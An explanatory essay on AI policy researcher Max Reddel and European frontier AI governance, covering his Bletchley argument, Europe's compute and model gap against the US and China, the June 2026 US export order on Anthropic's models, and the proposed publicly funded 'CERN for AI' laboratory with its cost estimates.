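# Max Reddel on Europe's role in frontier AI safety and global AI governance

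## Who Max Reddel is and why he thinks frontier AI needs governing

Max Reddel is an AI policy researcher in Brussels. He leads Arq, an independent foundation that works on preparing Europe for very capable AI systems. Before that he ran the Advanced AI programme at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that Arq grew out of in 2026. He studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and what the European Union can do about a technology that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. He thinks regulation alone will not give Europe much of a say. He and his colleagues have argued for a large public laboratory, a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics centre near Geneva. CFG also published recommendations for the international AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024.

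These proposals rest on a claim Reddel made in November 2023 that companies can make their models more powerful by spending more on them, while nobody, including the companies, can fully explain how the models work.

### From CFG to Arq

Reddel joined CFG, then called the International Center for Future Generations, in November 2022. He started as a researcher on advanced AI and later took over the programme, as reported in Centre for Future Generations' *Announcing*. He had studied AI, policy analysis, sociology, philosophy and cognitive science. According to his staff biography, Centre for Future Generations' *Max Reddel*, he came from the Odyssean Institute, where he was "Deep Uncertainty Lead". Planners use "deep uncertainty" to describe situations in which experts cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, so it makes sense to look for policies that do tolerably well in many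 of them. His team at CFG later applied much the same approach to European AI policy. Before the Odyssean Institute, he ran communications for the Swiss branch of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, where he worked on extreme poverty, animal welfare and institutional decision-making.

At CFG he set the programme's direction and oversaw its research on international cooperation, the design of new institutions, the geopolitics of AI and the governance of computing power. The biography also says he sits on the board of the Talos Network, which trains people for AI governance careers in the EU, and makes forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He also belongs to an expert coalition that advises the European Commission on governing new technologies fairly across generations.

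The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, its statement on the founding of Arq, that official EU strategies cited its research and that its staff regularly briefed senior policymakers in private, in the European institutions and in national governments. It adds that preparedness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) has gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions. The board said it spun out the programme because this shift and the speed of the field meant the subject now warranted its own institution.

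CFG made these claims about itself while celebrating. It names none of the strategies, and outsiders cannot check private briefings. Other evidence gives some support to the claim about the mainstream. In April 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, and in July it published the findings of more than 100 experts on competitiveness, sovereignty and security (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). So the Commission was paying attention by then. It is unclear how much of that attention was due to CFG, since a run of striking model releases would probably have produced some of it anyway.

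Arq is financially and operationally independent of CFG. It plans to continue the existing work and extend it to the readiness of institutions and the resilience of society. It was operating by the spring of 2026, when Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a vacancy for an operations associate at Arq in Brussels with a deadline of 1 June. CFG's old programme page, *Advanced AI*, shows a team of eight, and at least four of them moved to Arq: Reddel, Daan Juijn as director of research, Alex Petropoulos as chief of staff, and the researcher David Janků.

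Juijn and Petropoulos also co-wrote Europe 2031, a fictional scenario of European decline that drew wide attention in June 2026. On Europe 2031's *About* page (2026), the contributors describe Arq as a think tank that prepares Europe for "transformative AI", which they expect to change life as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did. Arq paid for items including the website and professional translation, but the contributors wrote in a personal capacity, and Reddel was not one of them.

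### Who signed what

Reddel has published alone, with co-authors and as head of a team, so it is easy to credit him with other people's opinions. Attributing each claim to the people who put their names to it avoids this mistake.

Reddel is the only author named on his article about the Bletchley summit, the main source for the argument below. He co-wrote the op-ed calling for a CERN for AI with its first author, Bálint Pataki, a policy researcher on his team, and its claims belong to both. He is eighth of eleven authors on the report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which is good evidence that he accepted its main conclusions, but not that he wrote any particular sentence or estimate.

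People who reported to Reddel wrote CFG's AI preparedness report, which sets out twenty policy options meant to work across five futures for AI, from a plateau in progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Its lead author, Janků, had moved to Arq by the time he presented it in Brussels on 2 June 2026, according to the event notice, Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*. The report indicates what Reddel's programme was working on, and as its director he probably agrees with most of it, but it is not enough to establish his view on a disputed point.

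In June 2026 Juijn said that Europe should assume it has "by default" lost the competition to build frontier language models, as quoted in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI*. Pataki and Reddel had called a CERN for AI the EU's best chance of a seat at the table. Anyone who attributed Juijn's remark to Reddel would conclude that Reddel had given up on his best-known proposal, but the remark is no evidence of that.

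The "Max" who debates Europe 2031 with the policy analyst Frederike Kaltheuner in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a podcast transcript by Jahangir (2026), is Maximilian Negele, not Reddel. Negele is a research affiliate at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and previously led work on European frontier AI at the research organisation RAND. He and Reddel both signed the AGI report.

### The terms of the debate

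Which AI systems count as "frontier" changes over time. In 2023 Reddel's examples were ChatGPT, Claude and the image generators Dall-E 3 and Midjourney, a list that is now out of date. AGI is a threshold that a future frontier model might cross, and authors set it at different points. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) uses the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This economic test leaves out manual labour and does not require consciousness.

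Compute means the chips and processing time that go into training a model and then running it. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Counts like this let outsiders compare models without seeing inside them. By June 2025, 33 models had reached the training scale that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to reach, and European developers had made two of them, both from the French company Mistral, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's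 *Public AI Policy Brief*.

Digital sovereignty is Europe's ability to use, control and make choices about key technology without another state or company being able to cut it off. Negele distinguishes it from competitiveness, because a region may earn a great deal from AI and still lack sovereignty if someone abroad can switch the systems off. Kaltheuner finds this view too narrow, because even with guaranteed access, Europe could see most of the profits go elsewhere and its start-ups could depend on suppliers that compete with them. In the preparedness report, the Centre for Future Generations team also applies the term to physical infrastructure, recommending a high-security sovereign data centre and a map of Europe's semiconductor dependencies.

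### The argument of the Bletchley article

In November 2023 the British government hosted a two-day summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries attended, along with companies and researchers. The resulting Bletchley Declaration supported scientific research into the safety of frontier AI, with particular concern for biotechnology and cybersecurity. A week later Reddel published *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* on CFG's website to explain to a general audience why frontier AI deserved a summit.

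He begins with how the models are made. In ordinary software, engineers work out a solution to a problem and write it as instructions that people can read. If a bridge collapses, its designers can go back over each step and find the mistake, and much the same is true of a conventional program. Frontier models have no such record of design decisions. Their developers write a learning algorithm and run it on an enormous dataset. In a language model, the algorithm has the network predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a vast number of times to produce the finished network. Reddel describes these systems as "grown" and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compared writing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

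Developers therefore cannot simply inspect a model to learn how it works. A neural network consists of tables of billions of numbers, with no written rules or reasons. Reddel quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who conceded that developers cannot quite tell why a model gave a particular answer or got something wrong, though he added that understanding was improving.

Reddel writes that in advanced AI "brawn beats brains", meaning that more data and computing power have improved models more dependably than clever new designs. A company can therefore make its models more capable by spending more, without first understanding how they work. He cites the $45 billion in private capital that AI companies raised between January and September 2023, and a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, that within 18 months his company would train models 100 times larger than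 the best at the time.

Together, the premises imply that as spending makes AI systems more capable, the gap between their capability and our understanding of them widens. Faults that are a nuisance in weak systems become dangerous in more capable ones, and developers will struggle to fix them if they don't know why a model misbehaves.

Reddel's conclusion is mild, given his alarming premises. He calls the research promised at Bletchley "a great step in the right direction" and asks for no licences, limits on training or new institutions. He also concedes that policymakers should not neglect older kinds of AI. One of his examples fits his own definition poorly. A self-driving car that endangers other road users is a real hazard, but its software was hardly a frontier model in 2023.

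Society governs many things it does not fully understand. Relying on trials, doctors prescribed some medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked, which suggests that testing AI models can partly make up for not being able to explain them. But a drug trial tests one drug for a stated use, while people put a general-purpose model to uses that no tester thought of, and a stronger model may arrive before testers have finished with the last one.

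The article also leaves open why understanding lags behind capability. The problem may be very hard, or investors may pay for capability while almost nobody pays for understanding, in which case public money could narrow the gap. The second explanation fits Reddel's later campaign for a public laboratory much better. If the problem is hard however much anyone spends on it, the premises support slowing the growth of capability instead.

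### How the argument holds up in 2026

The claim about capability has held up. By June 2026, Europe 2031 stated that AI produces most of the software at the leading laboratories and is beginning to run its own research. This strengthens Reddel's worry, because people now have to understand systems that other systems helped to build.

In the same month, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. In the discussion that Jahangir published, Negele attributed the order partly to a quarrel between the administration and the company, and partly to real concern that a specific method could "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. This is one informed observer's interpretation of a decision made in private. If he is right, doubts about whether a leading developer could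 control its own model were serious enough to help prompt government action almost three years after Bletchley. The episode is evidence only about control, since a company might understand its model better than in 2023 and still be unable to prevent a jailbreak.

"Brawn beats brains" needs more correction, because it understates how much better algorithms and data matter. In a later overview of trends in AI, the Centre for Future Generations still treats the returns to computing power as remarkably consistent, but it lists the growing efficiency of algorithms and data as a separate trend. It also describes a newer use of compute, in which developers let a finished model "think longer" about each question to improve its answers. Good answers can in turn serve as training data for the next model. A tally of training FLOP therefore misses some of what makes a current model strong, which makes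 it harder for regulators to identify dangerous models by the size of their training runs. This hardly weakens the case for concern, because developers have more ways to raise capability without understanding the result.

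## Where Europe stands against the United States and China

If companies can make AI models stronger without understanding them, it matters which governments can inspect those models, set conditions on them or do without them. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a December 2025 report for RAND Europe and CFG, Negele and colleagues argue that European governments can do rather little of this. The report reviews about 300 publications. Reddel is one of its eleven authors, who say they agree on the core argument but may differ on specific claims.

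### When AGI might arrive

The report judges AGI by whether it can do economically useful cognitive work, and finds that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A test that also required physical work would probably give a later date, because robots lag behind chatbots, while one that required only automating AI research might give an earlier date.

The forecasts that Negele and colleagues collected differ by decades. In 2023, the typical AI researcher surveyed gave a 25% chance of a similar level of machine intelligence by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by the 2040s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, but by late 2024 it was 2031. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI found a median of 2080 to 2090 for formal models and the mid-2040s for forecasts based on judgement. Heads of AI companies, who have a commercial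 interest in the technology, expect AGI within two to five years.

The eleven then looked for anything that might stop progress first. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together these give a yearly growth in "effective compute" of

$$5 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 14$$

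which is close to the 15-fold figure in the report. Several things could slow it. AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total capacity. Developers had already used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024, and investors may lose patience. The authors found developers working around each of these limits, for instance by having models attempt problems, checking the answers and training on the results. They concluded that no single bottleneck makes AGI in this period implausible.

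They claim only that this is a reason to plan for AGI. The weakest step in their argument is the inference that more compute will give models the abilities they lack. They give the example of an assistant that was trained on American tax returns and cannot handle European ones. They also take seriously the view that AGI needs several new scientific ideas, which nobody can schedule.

Their research stopped in November 2025, and events since then make the earlier dates more likely. *Europe 2031* (2026) recounts how European sceptics took the weak reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as proof of a bubble while coding agents in Silicon Valley were starting to automate software engineering.

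### How far behind Europe is

The main comparisons from Negele and colleagues are below. A model counts as "notable" if it set a benchmark record, is highly cited, is historically important, or is widely used.

| Measure | Europe | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing capacity | 5% | 75% | 14% | 2025 |
| Notable new models | 3 | 40 | 15 | 2024 |
| Share of top AI researchers employed | 8%, plus 8% in the UK | a majority | 12% | 2022 |
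| Share of AI start-up investment | 6% | not given | not given | first half of 2024 |
| Distance behind the best models | 6–12 months | leads | 3–6 months | 2025 |

The compute shares are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. For mid-2026, *Europe 2031* gives Europe 5 per cent and the United States 80 per cent. The American increase may come from a different way of counting, but Europe shows no sign of catching up.

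The investment figure is less reliable. *AI Preparedness* (2026), a follow-up report from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the EU's share of AI venture funding in early 2024 at 12 per cent, against 74 per cent for the United States. The EU figure is double the earlier estimate for about the same period. Europe's share is small in both estimates, but the exact number is too uncertain to base an argument on.

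As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from American companies, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. A year earlier, Europe's best model was Mistral's Magistral Medium, which scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. China's DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 88.

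Negele and colleagues argue that even a lag of six to twelve months matters, because customers mostly pay for the best model and that income finances the next one. OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025, while Mistral expected $60 million for the year. Negele and colleagues also expect the gap to widen as leading laboratories use their models to speed up their own research.

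Europe's AI plans are big by its own standards. The EU's InvestAI programme aims for €200 billion, of which about €7 billion is new public money. In 2025 alone, the large American cloud companies announced almost €300 billion of spending on AI data centres. Science|Business reported that in June 2026 the Commission proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. American capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027, so Europe could meet its target and still be further behind.

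Funding is only one of Europe's disadvantages. European industry paid 158 per cent more for electricity than American industry in 2023, and approval for a new European data centre takes about 48 months. Pension funds, which could finance long-term bets, hold assets worth 32 per cent of GDP in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. Europe does better at using AI. In one survey, 80 per cent of European respondents said their organisation used it somewhere, against 82 per cent in North America, although usage data from Anthropic put the United States clearly ahead.

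### What Europe has to bargain with

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Almost every leading AI chip depends on them. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own and failed. The Netherlands and its partners can therefore, in principle, influence who can build the computers behind frontier AI.

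Europe's leverage through ASML is hard to use in practice, especially against Washington. ASML relies on an American laser division, and US export rules reach foreign products that contain American technology. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy. EU members mostly set their own export controls, so a foreign government can put pressure on The Hague alone. The Dutch did block sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, but under American pressure.

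The other asset is the Single Market, with about 440 million consumers and 17 per cent of world GDP. As training costs rise, American developers need foreign customers to recover them. In return for access, the EU could ask, for example, for assurances about models or a commitment to build computing capacity. Negele and colleagues warn that this works only while Europe stays attractive and its rules predictable, because a company can offer Europeans a reduced product instead of meeting the EU's terms.

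### From weakness to dependence

The report describes a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which Europe has no leading models of its own and buys them from abroad. European companies and public services organise their work around these models, which makes switching expensive. The supplier's government can restrict access or hint that it might. A European government worried about losing access is less free to insist on safety conditions that the supplier or its government dislikes.

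The Biden administration set a precedent for restricting allies when it adopted export rules, since revoked, that limited how many advanced chips 18 EU member states could import.

The harm from a cut-off depends on the alternatives. A nine-month-old model will translate documents well, but it may be a poor defence against attackers who have the newest one. The link between having a frontier model and having influence in safety negotiations is weaker, and the report itself contains counterexamples. Britain has no British-owned frontier developer, yet its AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million, has wide access to American models for testing. The EU's AI Office has a larger jurisdiction but started with €46 million. Singapore gathered a broad coalition of researchers around shared safety priorities. Britain and Singapore suggest that technical expertise can bring some influence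 without a frontier model, and it costs much less than building one.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so outsiders know its wording only through Anthropic.

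In the last full week of June, Washington let a select group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained access from 1 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The public was without Fable for 19 days, which news reports rounded to two weeks (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) or "roughly three weeks".

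The episode confirms that a cut-off can happen, even to allies. Six months earlier, Negele and colleagues had written that Europe's wide access to leading models was not guaranteed. The episode is much weaker evidence of coercion, because Washington asked nothing of Europe, American customers lost the models too, and 19 days is too short for lasting economic damage. The order also named only two models, so users could switch to older ones or to competitors' models.

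The legal precedent may matter more than the interruption. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law because it governed who may merely use a model. Courts might reject that reading of the law, but if it stands, a future administration can use it too. The settlement also affects Europe's influence on AI safety, since Anthropic made its security commitments to the US government and Europeans will have to accept whatever the two agreed.

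### A report first, then twenty options

In December 2025 the eleven authors asked the President of the Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", but stopped short of recommending large programmes. The report would be modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A politically senior lead author with technical credibility would write it in about six months with a small team of experts. It would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and how it can contribute to international stability.

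The obvious objection to asking for a report about an emergency is that it may not lead to action. A year after the Draghi report, governments and EU institutions had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11 per cent, a figure that Negele and colleagues quote themselves. They answer that mistakes would be expensive and Europe may get few attempts. Hundreds of billions of euros in data centres could be wasted if the technology changes direction. AGI would also affect defence, tax, labour and energy policy at once, so somebody has to work out the trade-offs before each ministry sets its own policy. This is a fair argument for planning the largest investments carefully, but a poor reason to delay cheap measures such as hiring people who understand the models.

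Within months, CFG published *AI Preparedness*, with twenty options of its own. The online policy explorer credits Janků, Bogerd and four colleagues, with Reddel listed fourth. *AI Preparedness* acknowledges that Europe is unlikely to build frontier systems that compete with those of the best-funded American and Chinese laboratories, but it still recommends a CERN for AI, mainly as a home for research into trustworthy AI.

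They tested their options against five futures. In Plateau, progress slows and capable models spread widely. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China put speed before safety. In Diplomacy, an accident or a credible warning pushes governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own development.

The team began with more than forty proposals. Seven CFG staff members independently scored each from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and judged how it would fare in each future. They also stated their confidence in it and voted for their ten favourites. They flagged a proposal as potentially controversial if three or more of them saw serious downsides to it in a particular future. The team kept the twenty proposals that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes.

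Special Compute Zones are areas where developers could build data centres under simplified rules. Governments would approve sites in advance, preferably at old coal plants that still have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts, and a single office would handle permits. The idea scored 3 for urgency, 2 for tractability and 2 for difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations rates domestic computing capacity as critical in the Arms Race and Takeoff scenarios. In Big AI, the zones offer an alternative to foreign cloud providers, and in Diplomacy they could house equipment for checking that countries keep their agreements. The case for them is hardest to make in Plateau, where demand may disappoint. It still holds because private companies would pay for the buildings, so the public would lose only some planning work if no developers came, a much smaller risk than funding a data centre of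 the same size.

The method is useful for spotting policies that would help in only one future, but it is less convincing as a way to rank policies. All seven evaluators worked for the organisation making the recommendations, and CFG had already proposed Special Compute Zones to the Commission in July 2025. The annex gives no formula for combining the scores, and none of the published assessments identifies a future in which an option would do harm. The summary includes hiring AI experts and hardening models against misuse among the six most urgent measures, but the conclusion replaces them with semiconductor policy and simpler digital regulation.

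The six authors also insist that the options form a system and that partial implementation risks leaving Europe with fragments. This is hard to reconcile with the search for robust policies, because a plan that needs all its parts is fragile if some of them will probably fail. They rate three of the twenty options as politically hard to achieve, including the common capital market that is supposed to finance much of the rest.

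### Europe 2031 and the data centre objection

*Europe 2031*, which two of Reddel's colleagues at Arq co-wrote without him, illustrates the same worry with a story, running to March 2031, in which Europe commits further to sovereignty without gaining leverage. In 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country, and most of Europe is placed in the second tier. By the end of the story, the United States is demanding control of ASML.

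The Anthropic order came within days of the scenario's publication, and Jahangir noted that the scenario had placed such an event in 2029. The two events are only loosely similar, because in the scenario a shortage of computing power leads to lasting rationing that favours some allies over others, whereas the real order was short-lived, was made on security grounds and treated all foreigners alike.

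The scenario's first recommendation is to bring tens of gigawatts of computing capacity to Europe. In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (July 2026), Weiler objects that this rests on unstated assumptions, including that location brings control. A data centre in Germany that runs American models on American chips still needs replacement chips, software updates and permission to use the model. Kaltheuner likewise argued on Jahangir's podcast that Europe's dependence goes deeper than access to frontier models.

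*Europe 2031* accepts that Europe cannot build this infrastructure alone. It proposes working with American providers on condition that the sites stay under European jurisdiction and Europe is guaranteed access to frontier AI. It argues that Europe should make itself indispensable, and that half-hearted self-sufficiency would be worse. Bargaining jointly with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada would give Europe more leverage. The Centre for Future Generations considers foreign-owned data centres acceptable for ordinary commercial use, but says defence and intelligence work may need European or public ownership.

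The June 2026 order shows that only the US government could guarantee Europe's access to American models, and Europe would need leverage to hold it to that commitment. The order covered people by nationality, wherever they were, so moving Fable to a server in Frankfurt would not have restored anyone's access. A promise from Anthropic would not have helped either, because the company had to obey its own government. Data centres in Europe reduce the damage from a cut-off but do not remove the dependence. Chips already in place can keep running European or open-weight models during a dispute, and American companies with expensive sites in Europe have something to lose.

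### Where the goals help and hinder each other

*Europe 2031* puts sovereignty first on the view that Europe needs agency before it can do anything about AI risk. It says there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, and it expects a stronger Europe to be a more responsible counterweight to the major powers. That is plausible given Europe's record on rights, but governments might behave differently once they had more to lose from slowing down. Negele and colleagues themselves warn that states competing for AGI may cut corners on testing, and a European state could do the same.

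Some measures serve all three goals. Experts in government can judge a supplier's safety claims, negotiate a better contract and spot a bad investment. Research into making open-weight models resistant to misuse would let Europe host its own systems more safely, although the Centre for Future Generations admits that full protection may be technically impossible. Until someone solves that problem, sovereignty and safety will conflict over open-weight models, because anyone free to modify a model locally can also remove its safeguards.

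Competitiveness and sovereignty conflict over how quickly to adopt AI. A hospital or carmaker that adopts the best American model today becomes more productive but also more dependent on its American supplier. But requiring European models can make organisations less secure. In the scenario, Germany and France propose such a requirement to protect organisations, and those that switched to European suppliers in advance have weaker defences when a wave of ransomware arrives.

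In *AI Preparedness*, Janků and colleagues present competitiveness, sovereignty and global leadership as goals to pursue together. The December 2025 report states more frankly that Europe cannot maximise innovation, minimise every risk, keep full privacy and sovereignty, and also avoid heavy spending. Reddel signed both. Data centres and energy supplies would cost by far the most, while safety research is cheap by comparison. The seven evaluators gave safety research top marks for urgency and political tractability, and rated it the easiest to carry out of the six most urgent measures. Governments could fund it now, before deciding how many gigawatts Europe needs.

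## A public European laboratory for trustworthy AI

Reddel's most expensive proposal for Europe is a public AI laboratory. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does for physics, but she left the details open. Later that year *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), which Reddel wrote with three co-authors, set out nine features such an institution would need and estimated its cost. In early 2025 he and four co-authors turned the idea into an institutional design in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025).

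The laboratory's purpose would be to invent trustworthy AI, which in EU usage means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. No existing model provably meets that standard, according to Reddel and Pataki's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (2024).

### The 2024 plan

Juijn and colleagues would have the laboratory run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the patterns inside a neural network do. Another is building systems with mathematical proof that they stay within set limits. The laboratory would also train large models of the familiar kind to earn money and gain experience.

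The laboratory would need a well-known chief scientist to attract other researchers, someone from industry who has built large computing clusters, and a chair who can handle national governments. The researchers would work together in one place. The chips could be elsewhere, on at most five campuses, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange results and long distances slow that exchange.

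The proposed laboratory would have two tiers of security, based on a five-level scale from RAND. Most research would be fairly open, with protection against amateurs and opportunistic criminals (levels 1 and 2). Dangerous models and sensitive defence work would get levels 3 and 4. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best state hackers.

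Companies would contribute money and know-how and turn the research into products. Participating governments and companies would hold something like shares and receive part of the income from licences and paid access to models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest that this income could be reinvested in research or used to lower taxes.

### What the money would buy

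The central estimate is €31.5 billion over three years, with a range of €30 billion to €35 billion. Juijn and colleagues publish their assumptions, so readers can check the calculation.

| Item | Assumption | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13bn |
| Connections between chips | 28% extra within racks, 15% between them | €5bn |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €14m per megawatt for 470 megawatts | €6.5bn |
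| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5bn |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5bn |
| Other operations | lump sum | €1bn |

Two lines do not quite follow from the assumptions. The connections should cost about €5.6 billion, and the energy only about €0.9 billion. The differences cancel out, so the total does not change.

Reddel and Pataki compare the cost to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to take that much from the existing EU budget, and suggest common borrowing, as the EU did in the pandemic, or a pool of EU, national and private money. They also argue that a large investment is the cautious choice, because a second-rate model may find no customers, while Europe could rent out the chips if the research failed. That fallback is weaker than it sounds, because AI chips last only four years on average,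 by Petropoulos and colleagues' estimate. Their resale value therefore falls quickly, and the laboratory would soon need new ones.

### Adapting the ARPA model

The Draghi report recommended research agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence agency whose projects included the forerunner of the internet. Such an agency hires unusually able programme directors, gives each of them a budget and a hard problem, and lets them fund whoever can help. Programmes last a fixed five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a programme success rate of around 10 per cent if the successes were big enough.

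In their version, a candidate director would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts. If the plan passed, the director would gain wide freedom over hiring, grants and partners, subject to outside reviews at agreed milestones. "Systems engineers" would move between the programmes and look for practical uses.

The blueprint departs from ARPA mainly by adding permanent in-house teams. ARPA has few researchers of its own and pays universities and companies to do the work. That suits open research that many countries can share, but it is a poor way to train a very large model or to protect a discovery that could help attackers, so the in-house teams would handle those projects. Spreading the other programmes across Europe also gives more governments a reason to pay.

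The proposal also changes the governance. Politicians from the member countries would sit on the board, appoint the executive director and decide on major releases, but they would not run daily operations. Industry would only advise. The laboratory would publish its models' weights at first. As the models became more dangerous, it would license them to vetted companies instead, and it would eventually run the riskiest ones itself and sell access.

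They favour setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work just ten months after the Commission proposed it, but had only 36 staff by the end of 2023. It blamed a small administration and a shortage of specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require.

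### Would it put more into safety?

Juijn and colleagues give two reasons why companies underinvest in safety. Companies are racing one another, so they see time spent on safety as lost ground. They also copy one another's methods, which leaves promising but risky alternatives without funding. Juijn and colleagues cite OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team computing power, failed to provide it and later disbanded the team. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence* adds an estimate that the AI industry spends about 2 per cent of its research budget on safety, compared with 50 to 90 per cent in other industries.

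The blueprint would reserve at least 25 per cent of computing power and staff spending for foundational research, so that quick commercial wins could not crowd it out. A fixed minimum protects this research better than good intentions would. The 25 per cent is not directly comparable with the industry's 2 per cent, because the foundational programmes include work on more reliable reasoning, which makes models more capable as well as safer.

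Public ownership removes the shareholders, but some of the pressure would remain. The laboratory has to earn money, and the governments on its board would want competitive models in return for their billions. A government that founded the laboratory to reduce its dependence on America might be impatient with a director who delayed a release for safety reasons.

### Reddel's verdict on the Commission's plans

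In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, and compared the plan to CERN. Interviewed for *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025), Reddel called the sum "very promising" but added, "We're not done yet, right?" He wanted to know where the sites would be and how they would operate, and he hoped for a strategy of risky research bets.

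In its AI Continent Action Plan in April, the Commission proposed up to five gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each. Reddel's colleagues Juijn and Janků, in *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, welcomed the computing power but asked who would use it, since few European companies besides Mistral could. They wanted a research institution alongside the gigafactories, and thought that RAISE, the Commission's planned Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become one.

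The Commission presented its strategy for RAISE in October 2025. It is "trying to do too many things at once", Reddel said in Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*. He told the Commission to choose between three roles:

- **Helping academics.** RAISE would give university researchers computing power and grants. This is the closest to its current design, but Europe has few AI companies to exploit the results, so much of the economic benefit could go abroad.
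- **Driving innovation.** RAISE would become an ARPA-style agency like Germany's SPRIND, which funds breakthrough technologies. It would need programme directors who can act quickly, whereas the planned network has many partners and probably needs consensus.
- **Running a frontier laboratory.** RAISE would hire its own researchers and train leading models. This is the full CERN for AI, and it would need far more money, sooner than the next EU budget in 2028 could provide it.

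The options become more expensive and more centralised down the list, and they do more for European sovereignty. Reddel worried that a compromise would undercut all three. His warning is sensible for a body with a small budget, but it fits poorly with the Centre for Future Generations' own advice. A few months earlier, the centre had asked for a RAISE that combined a central laboratory with an ARPA-style network and scientific applications. RAISE as the Commission designed it could not afford all of that, though an institution with €30 billion perhaps could.

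### How much computing power would the EU control?

Each GB200 contains two graphics processors, so the 2024 plan calls for about 400,000. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000. That looks like enough, but Centre for Future Generations pointed out that member states and businesses would allocate at least 83 per cent of the capacity. The EU would be left with at most

$$0.17 \times 500{,}000 = 85{,}000$$

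processors, about a fifth of what the plan requires.

The numbers have since changed. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each, at a total cost of about €30 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). If all seven were built with the minimum number of chips, 17 per cent of the total would be 119,000 chips.

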